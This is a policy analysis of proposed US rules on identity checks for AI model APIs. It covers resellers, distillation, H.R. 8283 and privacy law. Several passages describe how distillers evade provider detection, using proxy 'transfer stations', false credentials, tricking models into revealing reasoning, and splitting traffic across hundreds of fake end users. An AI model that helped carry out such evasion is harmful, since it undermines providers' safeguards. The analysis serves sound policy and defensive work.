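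A lawmaker could drop the nationality test and require identity checks on every customer who spends more than a certain amount or wants certain capabilities. California's SB 1047 would have treated American and foreign customers alike, though it covered only those renting enormous amounts of computing power. However, the 2024 proposal rests on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that these powers allow Commerce to regulate transactions entirely among Americans or the transmission of information. The doubt about domestic transactions would apply directly to a rule making American developers verify American customers. The doubt about transmitting information applies more strongly to an API, which sells text, than to a rented server. A rule that checked everyone would therefore probably need an act of Congress.

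### Who handles a request, and what can they see?

The draft imagines a short chain, in which a provider sells to a customer, sometimes through a reseller. CNAS describes a longer one for model APIs, and sorts what companies can learn about a request into four kinds of signal:

- Prompt signals are what the customer asks for and what the model answers.
- Identity signals include the account details, the payment method and whether the credentials belong to the person using them.
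- Network signals show where the request comes from.
- Behavioural signals include the volume of requests, repeated patterns across many accounts, and how quickly a customer moves to a new model.

| Who handles the request | What it can see | Effect on what others see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer selling through its own API | Nearly everything, in all four categories | None, because it runs the model itself |
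| Cloud provider selling a developer's model | Nearly everything, for models it runs | The developer may see little or nothing |
| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | Which customer sent each request | Can replace the customer's identity and network origin with its own, and splits traffic among several companies |
| Routing software that the customer runs itself, such as LiteLLM | No outside company is involved | Hides nothing alone, but works alongside bought credentials and anonymous networks |
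| Transfer station | Ranges from everything to very little | Hides identity and origin, and mixes suspicious traffic with ordinary traffic |

The proxy networks that Anthropic described in its account of distillation were transfer stations, which resell access to American models without permission, mostly to people in China. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Another operator, CloseAI, lists the cost of being banned as an ordinary business expense.

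A transfer station can hide everything except the prompt, which the model needs in order to answer. The company that runs the model is therefore best placed to notice misuse, but only the company that signs up a customer can check who the customer is. A developer that sells directly both runs the model and signs up the customer. When a customer uses the model through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer.

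Most of the general AI bills of 2026 regulate frontier developers. A law that placed the whole duty on them would either miss customers who buy through clouds or hold developers responsible for customers they cannot see. The duty to notice misuse fits the company that runs the model for the customer, which CNAS calls the model host, and the duty to verify identity fits the company that opens the customer's account. These are usually the same company.

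Routing services such as OpenRouter know their customers but don't run the models. CNAS notes that OpenRouter has no obligation to tell model hosts who is behind a request. The draft cloud rule would require resellers to have their own written identification programs, a requirement that would suit both American and foreign routing services. Routing software that customers run themselves needs no separate rule, because the customer still needs an account with a host and no other company is involved.

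The draft's rules on resellers fit transfer stations badly, so the check when an account opens matters more against them. The draft defines a foreign reseller by what it does, so a transfer station would count as one even if it never admitted to reselling. But a host that does not know it is dealing with a reseller will not ask for a written program, and a business that trades in false credentials could easily write a false program.

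### Is every business that builds on a model a reseller?

The draft defines a reseller as someone who holds an account to offer infrastructure to a third party "in whole or in part". This definition is easy to apply to rented computing, because the third party either gets computing power or doesn't. But nearly every business customer of a model API passes on some of the model's work. The Lisbon company gives its cafés a table of figures that the model took from their receipts, while another company might put its own logo on a general chatbot and pass on almost everything the model can do.

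If the words "in part" covered both companies, the Lisbon founder would have to run an identification program for every café. If they covered neither, a transfer station could avoid the rules by adding a thin app on top of the model. One possible test is whether end users can write their own instructions and receive the model's answers largely unchanged. This would cover the general chatbot and leave out the receipt reader. It would not settle whether to cover an airline's customer-service assistant, which is meant to discuss lost luggage but may write computer code if a user phrases the request cleverly.

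BSA complained that cloud providers can't see inside a reseller's systems and so can't judge whether it is making an honest effort to prevent abuse. The complaint is weaker for model APIs, because every end user's requests reach the host. But the host can't tell the end users apart. A rule could require resellers, and businesses like the Lisbon company, to attach to each request a code that stands for one end user without naming them. The host could then see when one user was behaving strangely and ask the business who that user was.

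### What would trigger a report?

The draft requires a report on any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a powerful model. Those words alone might cover selling a model's answers to a foreign laboratory that trains on them. The rest of the section suggests they don't, because in its examples and the details it wants in a report, Commerce assumes that the American company supplies or operates the computing. A developer whose model's answers end up in a Chinese company's training data could not supply those details, because the Chinese company trains its model on machines it owns or rents.

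Even if a distiller trained its model on a covered American cloud, the report to Commerce would show that a foreign company was training a model, but not that the training data came from Claude. Heim and colleagues found that a cloud company could not verify what kind of data a customer was training on without access to the customer's code and data.

A law on model APIs that reused the training trigger could require reports on customers who openly buy distillation as a service, but not on competitors who copy a model in secret. CNAS gives the example of OpenAI, whose tools let business customers make custom-trained versions of its models. A foreign bank that bought this service would trigger a report if the training took place on the developer's machines and the resulting model met the draft's technical conditions.

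A better trigger would have to describe the copying itself. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as extracting a model's capabilities at scale, through unauthorised access, to develop models for a foreign adversary. A host can sometimes detect unauthorised access, for instance by discovering that a customer gave a false name, but it cannot observe what the customer later does with the answers. The definition also has no threshold for how many answers count as "at scale".

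According to CNAS, distillers may ask a model for new training examples, trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, have it remove errors from training data, or have it grade another model's work. The last two add to the problem because they look like ordinary business. For example, a company that sells homework software also sends a model thousands of answers to grade.

For this reason, a report would have to depend on suspicion, as a bank's does. The draft's "red flags", which providers would look for if they wanted an exemption from identity checks, are a starting point. Those flags concern hacking, so a model API would need its own, such as many accounts that send requests built on one template. Another is a fast switch to a new model. CNAS recounts that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.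 Many honest customers also rush to try new models, so this flag would be useful only in combination with others.

A rule for model APIs would need a separate reporting trigger for customers who seek help with an attack, because their questions may be the only sign. Reports based on those questions would give the government the content of customers' requests, which the cloud rule did not require.

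Two industry groups proposed relying more on customers. BSA thought customers rather than providers should make any reports on AI training, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's certification. Relying on customers could work for a reputable laboratory that trains a large model openly, but a company copying a model through false accounts will not report itself.

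BSA also warned that the reports required by the draft appeared to conflict with the Stored Communications Act. A reporting duty for model APIs would face the same objection unless Congress added an exception to the law, much as the Cloud Security Act tries to do for voluntary notices.

### What would a provider have to keep?

The draft's identity file would work for an API with few changes, but its log of the network address and time of each access would not. A person may log in to manage a rented server a few times a day, while an API customer's software may send 20,000 requests. Logging each request as an access would require 7.3 million entries a year for that customer alone, nearly all showing the same server. A daily total of requests for each end user would take up far less space and be more useful to an investigator.

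Providers and the government would also disagree about how long to keep these records. BSA asked Commerce to replace the draft's two-year minimum with a maximum of 90 days, arguing that stored identity data attracts thieves. For distillation, 90 days is probably too short, because a company may release a model months after collecting the answers used to train it. If officials then noticed that the new model resembled the provider's, the provider would already have deleted the customer's records.

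### One customer under two rules

The numbers in this example are invented. The Lisbon company has grown and now sells to 400 cafés. Its three founders own 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The company buys access to an American developer's model through an American cloud provider, and its product now includes an assistant that answers typed questions about a café's accounts. Each café generates about 50 requests a day, for a daily total of about 20,000.

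In March, a customer registered as a café starts sending 30,000 requests a day. It is really collecting answers for a foreign AI company and has found a way to make the assistant solve programming problems.

The first column below applies the 2024 proposal as Commerce wrote it. The second applies an adapted rule that covers model hosts, requires a code for each end user, and replaces the training trigger with one based on suspicion. It assumes that regulators treat an assistant limited to bookkeeping as a product, not resale.

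| Task | 2024 proposal, word for word | Adapted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the Lisbon company and its three founders | Cloud provider, because the account also allows it to rent servers | Cloud provider, because it runs the model |
| Verify the cafés | Nobody | Nobody, but the Lisbon company gives each one a code |
| Keep identity records | Cloud provider | Cloud provider; the Lisbon company keeps the list matching codes to cafés |
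| Keep usage records | Cloud provider, by network address | Cloud provider, by daily total for each code |
| Notice the false café | Nobody has to | Cloud provider |
| Report to the government | Nobody, because no training takes place on the provider's machines | Cloud provider, with the name and details the Lisbon company holds |

The cloud provider checks four identities under either rule, but the codes change what it can see. Without them, it sees one customer whose traffic has risen about 2.5-fold, from 20,000 to 49,950 requests a day, which might mean only that the Lisbon company is doing well. With them, it sees that one café's traffic has risen 600-fold and that the café is sending prompts about programming.

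The developer doesn't have to verify anyone under either rule, because it has no contract with the Lisbon company. If the company had bought the model directly, the adapted rule would require the developer, instead of the cloud provider, to verify it. Under the 2024 proposal, the developer would probably have no duty, and the company would go unchecked.

Under a strict reading of "in part", the Lisbon company would have been a reseller. If each café had two owners, the six-person firm would have to verify 400 businesses and 800 people. It might well catch the false café, or at least force it to produce better documents, but the other 399 cafés it checked would be real.

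The adapted rule can still fail if the foreign AI company registers 600 false cafés, each sending the usual 50 requests a day. It could then collect the same 30,000 answers without any single code looking unusual. To catch this, either the cloud provider would have to notice what the prompts were about, or the Lisbon company would have to question why it had gained 600 customers in a month.

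## Could the law punish abusers instead of checking every customer?

Congress could let providers decide how carefully to check their customers, and punish the people who deceive them. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) takes this approach to distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it with John Moolenaar on 15 April 2026. The government would identify foreign companies that copy American models without permission, publish their names, and consider cutting them off from American technology and money. Providers would not have to check any customer's identity. The bill covers only copying, so it would not affect a customer who wanted help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

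### What counts as an attack

The text of H.R. 8283 as introduced protects only closed models with American owners. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of such a model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
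- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of service that specifically prohibit using the model's answers to develop another model.

Under the bill, evading a provider's identity checks is one sign of an attack. A customer who gives a false name or breaks the provider's terms can still meet the definition even if the provider has no identity checks. A provider that checks nobody would lose little protection, so the bill gives it no new reason to start checking.

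Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from evidence including the volume and timing of requests, a focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Providers can't see what customers do with the answers, but the government could, for example, compare a burst of requests in March with a Chinese model released in June.

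The definition has no minimum scale. Suppose the Lisbon bookkeeping company uses 5,000 of a model's answers to train its own small receipt reader, although the provider's terms forbid this. This would seem to meet the definition and so make the company an "entity of concern", the bill's term for the foreigners it can punish. The term covers people and companies in China, Russia and other designated countries, companies controlled from there, and any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. An American company that did the same thing would not be an entity of concern.

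### The account sellers

The bill also covers proxy services that sell access to American models in places where the developers don't. It calls them "fraudulent account network providers" and defines them as foreign entities that knowingly and intentionally supply accounts to entities of concern that the model owner's location restrictions would otherwise keep out. The definition applies even if nobody copies a model. A Hong Kong business that sold a Claude account to a student in Shanghai for her English homework would meet it, because anyone foreign who is located in China is an entity of concern.

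An exception protects services that create or transmit location information so that people in those countries can use the internet for free expression. A virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, could therefore help a Chinese journalist read foreign news, even if some other users used it to reach Claude. The exception covers "this activity alone", so a VPN company that also sold ready-made Claude accounts would lose its protection.

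The definition does not cover American sellers. A foreign seller that asks its customers nothing might claim not to know that any of them were in China, but this would be a weak defence if it advertises on Chinese shopping platforms.

### The assessment and the penalties

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine which entities of concern had carried out extraction attacks and which were selling accounts. It would also describe their methods, any help they had from foreign governments, and the economic and security damage. Commerce would report the findings to Congress within 210 days and update the report annually for three years. It would also publish best practices for defence and set up a confidential channel for model owners to report attacks voluntarily.

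The bill provides three possible consequences for the companies that the assessment names.

| Consequence | Who decides | Who is exposed | Is it automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | Commerce | Those that conducted or directed attacks in the past year | Yes, once the assessment identifies them |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies, by majority vote | Attackers, account sellers that helped them, and affiliates at least 50 per cent owned | The vote is, but the listing is not |
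| Blocking sanctions on property and transactions | The President | Attackers and account sellers | No |

The Entity List vote is oddly timed. The agencies would have to vote within 210 days of enactment, but only on companies identified as having carried out or helped with attacks after the first assessment was complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, a new attack would have to occur and officials would have to trace it within the remaining 30. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would not qualify for the vote, though the President could still impose sanctions over them. They would probably also be too old for the public list. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due at the end of June, more than a year after those campaigns.

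The Commerce Department can already add companies to the Entity List. The bill would mainly add a deadline, a public record and a mandatory vote.

### The committee vote and what followed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April 2026, according to IAPS. The original text had the State Department carry out the assessment and Commerce report on it. Before the vote, the committee adopted Huizenga's amendment, which gave the State Department's tasks, including the public list, to Commerce. The amendment also removed the Secretary of State from the sanctions clause, leaving that power with the President. Putting the work in one department makes sense, since Commerce runs the Entity List and would receive the companies' reports. But Commerce would also have to write the strategy for working with allies that the bill requires, a job diplomats normally do.

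In May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 and need the equivalent of five full-time employees. The office expected very few additional people and companies to face penalties.

Huizenga then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation bill, H.R. 8800. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains almost the same text, with Commerce in charge. The House passed the defence bill in July, according to the Speaker of the House's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but it is unclear whether the House adopted Huizenga's amendment.

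On 11 November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed three China measures in the Senate's version of the defence bill. H.R. 8283 was not among them, but this is weak evidence of its absence because the article was about chips. Four days later, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Unless the Act passes in the final defence bill or separately, it will lapse in early January. Its supporters could then reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control, and the unanimous committee vote suggests that many Democrats would back it.

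### The White House memorandum

The day after the committee vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on adversarial distillation signed by the office's director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) quotes it as describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The memorandum gave some official support to a claim that had rested mostly on the companies' own accounts, but the government did not publish its evidence.

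In the memorandum, the administration committed to telling American AI companies about the attackers and their tactics, helping the companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them. It promised only to "explore a range of measures" on penalties. The Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) called this a crackdown, which was stronger than the actual commitment. On 24 April, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and sent a message to Beijing.

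IAPS criticised the memorandum for not addressing the advanced chips that distillers need to train their models, including chips they rent remotely outside China, and for leaving the penalties vague. Commerce has since dealt with part of this criticism through its November rule on remote access to chips, which covers Chinese companies whether or not they have copied anyone's model.

The administration can accuse a company publicly without H.R. 8283. In July, Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3. Under the bill, such an accusation would have to come from an assessment by several agencies, followed by a report to Congress. Hansen was still calling for Entity List penalties against Chinese labs in November,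 which suggests that the government had not yet imposed them on the firms American officials had named.

### Voluntary standards from NIST

Representatives Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. The bill would help providers defend themselves. One sponsor told Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

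The bill would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. NIST would have to start talking to companies within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of establishing them. The bill sets no deadline for establishing them, so the work could take years. It went to the House science committee.

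The standards could include advice on verifying business customers, as CNAS suggested for its own proposed guidance, but a company that profits from not checking its customers would ignore that advice.

### Objections to the bill

Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to narrow H.R. 8283 and then pass it. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, she argues that federal sanctions should not depend on a breach of a company's terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between providers, change often and may prohibit harmless conduct. She would punish only intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

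The Lisbon company's case supports her, since its receipt reader counts as an attack only because of a private contract. A law shouldn't rely on officials ignoring part of it, even if they would be unlikely to pursue a six-person firm, as the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of very few penalties suggests. But her own wording would exempt a Chinese laboratory that signed up under its real name and copied a model in open breach of the terms. Congress could avoid both problems by keeping the terms-of-service test only for companies tied to countries of concern.

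Maldonado also objects that the public list would probably rest on AI companies' accusations, which could harm an organisation that officials wrongly identified. Just Security expects the list and reports to improve accountability, because the government usually builds sanctions cases on records that the public never sees. But the bill adds to Maldonado's concern by barring officials from publishing a model owner's confidential information without its permission, so a company could accuse a competitor and keep the evidence private. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each listing, which would still let officials protect sources and technical details.

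She would also add explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. The bill already excludes training that the model's owner permits, but a foreign academic who distilled a model for a paper, against its terms, would not be protected. Finally, she asks the government to explain how its own AI development fits the same standard, since the Defense Department wants models without limits on lawful military use. She accepts that adapting a model the government has lawfully bought is a different matter. The objection has little legal force against H.R. 8283, which can punish only foreigners.

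IAPS supports the bill but thinks it would leave the government with too few tools. It wants to:

- investigate the antitrust and privacy laws that discourage companies from sharing information
- let agencies pass reports of attacks to one another
- stop federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern
- treat extraction attacks as connected to significant theft of trade secrets, which would open the way to sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property
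- require annual assessments for at least five years instead of three.

The trade-secret proposal is the hardest to defend, because a model's answers go to anyone who pays for them and are not secret in the ordinary sense. Congress can declare that copying them is trade-secret theft, but that would create a new kind of property right.

The problem with information sharing is more pressing. The bill lets model owners report to Commerce, but it has no antitrust protection for companies that share warnings with each other, and no exception to the privacy law that restricts what they may disclose about customers. Just Security proposes antitrust guidance first and then a statutory exemption, the sequence that the government followed for cybersecurity in 2014 and 2015. (The article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the agencies for that guidance.)

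Lawmakers proposed both missing provisions as amendments to the defence bill. Another House Rules Committee *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), from Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks. Gottheimer and Moolenaar proposed letting providers disclose communications and customer records to Commerce. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) lists their amendment as "Submitted" rather than "Made in Order", which suggests that the House never voted on it.

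Industry groups worry about the burden on cloud companies. Just Security accepts the concern and recommends licences and time to wind down existing contracts. It also defends letting the President decide whether to impose sanctions, because he can bargain with a threat that he can postpone or withdraw. This argument holds if the Chinese firms believe the threat, but Just Security concedes that past American responses to intellectual property theft give them reason to doubt it.

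### Punishing a customer whom nobody has identified

Anthropic says it traced the accounts in the February campaigns to three firms largely from technical clues, which suggests that the government could punish the largest copiers without identity checks. The government could also use intelligence reports and study the models those firms later released. The dates and patterns of requests may be better evidence than forged documents in a customer file.

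A smaller campaign would be harder to trace. When a laboratory buys answers through a transfer station, investigators may be unable to trace the purchase beyond the station. H.R. 8283 would let the government punish the station, but blocking sanctions would have little effect on a small Chinese reseller with no American property, and it could reopen under another name. Larger companies have more to lose. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that the bill's targets could include companies bigger than DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

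Suppose that copying a model would save a laboratory $50 million and that sanctions would cost it $200 million. If the laboratory thinks the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, the expected cost is $20 million, so copying still saves it money. That changes once the chance rises above 25 per cent. Identity checks could help raise the chance, because obtaining false identities in bulk involves more people and leaves more traces. Heavier sanctions would raise the cost of being punished. On these invented figures, either could deter the laboratory, but checks without a penalty would only make copying slower and more expensive.

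Sanctions alone would not keep a laboratory away from American models. Anthropic already refused to serve the three firms, but they got access under other names. Adding them to the Entity List might not change this because, as of June, API access did not count as a controlled export. Punishing one firm would also not stop others from using what it had copied. Just Security cites research that found Chinese laboratories adopt each other's published techniques and downloadable models.

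FDD Action's *Endorsements* (2026) claims that the bill closes a loophole in chip export controls that lets Chinese firms distill American models instead of training their own. The bill would make this riskier, but a firm could still do it if it could open an account.

Blocking sanctions would go further than an Entity List entry, because they would make it illegal for American providers to deal with the laboratory. Like the presidential ban that CNAS proposed, they would give providers a reason to find out who their customers are. The Congressional Budget Office counts the extra monitoring and blocking as a new federal burden on private companies, but puts the cost well below $214 million a year, the threshold at which Congress's rules on such burdens apply. Just Security expects even an Entity List entry to lead to more screening by cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms.

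H.R. 8283 would not specify what customer information providers must collect, how long they must keep it or how much checking is enough. It has no standard comparable to the "reasonable belief" standard for banks.

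## What would mandatory checks do to privacy and free speech?

Most customers subject to a mandatory check would have done nothing wrong, because a provider can find false accounts only by checking the honest ones too. The provider would then have a file identifying each customer, and it may also have a log of what each customer asked and what the model answered. The file alone raises fairly modest privacy concerns, but they become serious when a law requires the provider to link the file to the log, keep the log for longer, or give either one to the government.

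### Anonymous use

An API customer can currently stay fairly anonymous, because an email address need not contain a name and no law makes the provider check whose payment card it is charging. The argument against mandatory checks is that some people have lawful reasons to hide who they are when they use a model, that a check would link their name to their account and so to their requests, and that they can't be sure the provider will keep that link from a government, an employer or a thief. If all this is true, some of them will stop using the model.

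The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, raised this concern about the proposed cloud rule and named journalists, dissidents and frequent business travellers as especially vulnerable. The Global Network Initiative worried about civil society groups and marginalised people around the world (*GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, 2024).

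The best reply is that few of these people open API accounts. An exiled reporter who wants to translate a leaked document will probably use a chat window or an app someone else built. A law that checked only the account holder would not affect her or the Lisbon company's cafés. But this reply is weaker if the law also makes businesses attach a code to each end user, because someone then holds a list matching codes to people.

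CDT also argued that Americans would have to prove they were American. Foreign visitors can get a driving licence, so CDT expected providers to ask for passports, green cards or possibly birth certificates. This slightly overstates the problem. The draft counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, so proof of an American address might be enough.

### What the First Amendment protects

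In the United States, a challenge to the loss of anonymity would start from *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax, some of them signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". Ohio fined her $100 because its law required a name and address on campaign literature. The Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to her. It held that the First Amendment protects an author's choice to stay anonymous, and that a state can restrict that choice only through a law narrowly drawn to serve an overriding interest.

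A customer check differs from Ohio's law in two ways that help the government. Ohio required McIntyre to print her name for every reader to see, whereas an API customer would give it privately to a company. Ohio's law also applied only to political writing, while a customer check would cover uses as ordinary as extracting data from receipts. A court might therefore treat the check as a regulation of commerce that affects speech only incidentally, and apply a test that is easier for the government to meet.

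Government lawyers would also cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring visitors to pornographic websites to prove their age. But that decision relied on the state's power to keep such material from children. Age checks, like those in the GUARD Act, can also be done without revealing the visitor's identity to the website. A security check on adults who ask about chemistry would not be meant to protect children, and it would require those adults to identify themselves.

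Two other precedents would help challengers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required people to ask the Post Office in writing to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, because many would be afraid to ask. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's requirement that charities tell the state who their major donors were. California had collected donors' names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation. A law that required collecting every API customer's identity to find a few thousand false ones would have a similar problem.

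The government would then have to explain why something less intrusive would not work. In an autumn 2026 essay, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, listed heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement agencies and support for good cybersecurity practice as alternatives to KYC, and complained that nobody had tested them rigorously. Congress has already considered a less intrusive bill for distillation, H.R. 8283, which would punish those who copy models and leave other customers alone.

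No court appears to have decided whether a customer has a First Amendment right to use a model API without giving a name. A foreign customer abroad probably couldn't bring the case. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in Mexico from a search by American agents. These rulings would probably protect a rule aimed only at foreigners from most constitutional challenges, but Americans could still sue because they would have to prove their status.

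### Questions that people stop asking

Security researchers, academics and journalists often ask models how an attack works so that they can defend against it or write about it. Cato argues that many would stop asking if they knew a provider was cataloguing their questions for possible government review, or would switch to foreign or downloadable models, which no American lab can monitor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, expects people to hesitate to use AI to learn, express themselves and seek help if their chats have no privacy protection. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), a comment on the cloud rule, also treats the rule's identity checks as a threat to online free speech.

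The prediction that mandatory identity checks would deter people from asking some questions is plausible, but there are no mandatory checks on model APIs to test it against. Providers already monitor prompts for misuse, and many researchers use the models anyway. A new law would deter people further mainly by letting the government see their questions, so a law that required only identity checks should have a smaller effect than one that also required reports to the government.

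An identity check could let some researchers get answers to more questions. Cato imagines two people who enter the same prompt to map a network's exposed services. One is testing a rural hospital system's defences and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. Cato uses the example to show that labs can't tell innocent activity from criminal activity, and adds that criminals will lie if asked who they are. But if the prompts are identical, only information about the customer can distinguish the two people. If a provider had confirmed the tester's identity with the hospital, it could safely answer more of the tester's questions, which is the idea behind the proposals for verified access to cyber and biology tools.

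A freelance researcher with nobody to vouch for her might pass an identity check easily and still get refusals, because the provider can't learn her purpose from her name.

### What a thief could find

Cato describes a company that wants to buy AI access for its staff under a law that makes labs monitor customers doing cyber work. The lab asks how many accounts the company needs, what share will do cyber tasks and what those tasks are, and it keeps the company's logs for at least 30 days. Those answers might reveal the company's product plans or unpatched weaknesses in its clients' systems. Across thousands of customers, the records would show who was testing which systems and where the weak points were. One breach or dishonest employee could give attackers a list of targets that would not exist without the law.

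The argument depends on the law making a lab collect information it would not otherwise have. That is true of the description of the company's tasks but less true of its prompts, which the lab receives anyway. No federal bill proposed so far would require a provider to ask for such a description. Cato's example is therefore a better argument against asking customers their purpose, as SB 1047 and several think-tank proposals would have done, than against checking their names.

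Stored identity records would also be valuable to thieves. CDT predicted that providers would keep copies of passports to show auditors that they had done the checks. It asked the Commerce Department to require providers to destroy the copies promptly after verifying that a customer was a US person. It also wanted providers to keep less information about foreigners, and for less time than the two years proposed in the draft.

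Both requests seem reasonable, and granting them need not defeat the law's purpose. The banking rule requires a bank to keep notes on the documents it relied on, not copies. An API provider could destroy the passport scan within days, delete prompts after a month or so unless it was investigating the account, and keep only the customer's name and daily number of requests for the longer period a distillation inquiry requires.

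*Defending Human Agency In The Age Of Agentic AI* (Mondaq, 2026), an article adapted from a lawyer's talk to the Ethereum Foundation, proposes technical barriers that separate people's chats from their identities. An outside company could, for example, verify each customer, give the provider a code instead of a name, and release the name only under a court order. If each person's code stayed the same, the provider could still recognise a customer it had banned.

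A long retention period also prevents a company from protecting its customers by not keeping their data. Police used to send Google "geofence" warrants, which demand the records of every phone near a crime scene. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, recounts that these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, until it changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. A model provider legally required to keep its records could not make a similar change.

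Investigators have already tried to identify a person from his ChatGPT prompts. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a warrant that federal agents obtained in September 2025 to identify a child-exploitation suspect who had told an undercover officer about his ChatGPT conversations. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant ordered OpenAI to provide the user's names, account credentials and IP addresses. If identity checks were mandatory, a request like this would always produce a verified identity. That would help in this case, but it would be alarming if the prompt were about an abortion or a protest.

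CDT thought the draft's retention rule conflicted with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how much personal data companies may keep. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its demands were consistent with foreign privacy law because the information was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. The GDPR lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation only if that obligation comes from EU or member-state law, so a provider checking the Lisbon founder's identity to comply with an American law would need another justification.

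### Bank records, location records and prompts

The government would defend mandatory record-keeping by citing bank secrecy cases. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping duties in the Bank Secrecy Act. It reasoned that a bank seizes nothing from its customers by keeping records of transactions it took part in, and that the government would still need legal process to see them. The Court also rejected the banks' challenge to the reporting requirement for large cash transactions, but it did not decide the depositors' challenge because none of them had shown that they made transactions that large. Justice Lewis Powell, in a separate opinion joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, warned that much broader reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions, since financial dealings can reveal a person's beliefs and associations.

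Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a man accused of making untaxed whiskey had no Fourth Amendment interest in the cheques and deposit slips his banks had given federal agents. It reasoned that by sharing his affairs with the banks, he had taken the risk that they would pass them on. This became known as the "third-party doctrine".

The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine twice. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police needed a warrant for 127 days of records showing which phone masts a man's phone had used. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, it extended the protection to even two hours of Google location data, in the case of a credit-union robber whom police had found through a geofence warrant. The majority said such data was unlike "telephone numbers and bank records" and compared it to the emails,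 documents, photographs and calendars that people store on Google's servers but regard as their own.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as setting two questions: whether the information is highly sensitive, and whether the person shared it because they wanted the company to see or use it.

On this reading, an API customer's identity file probably has little protection. A name, address and registration number reveal much less than a person's movements, and the customer hands them over so that the provider can check them. Prompts are much harder to classify. They can be as revealing as a diary, and a customer wants the company's system to process them without necessarily wanting anyone at the company to read them. But a prompt is also a request for that system to use the information.

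Search engines are the closest comparison, and lower courts disagree about whether finding people by their search terms requires a warrant. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* contrasts a Colorado decision that required one with a Pennsylvania decision that did not. Both came before *Chatrie*, and the law firm expects litigation over how far that ruling extends. In May, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories.

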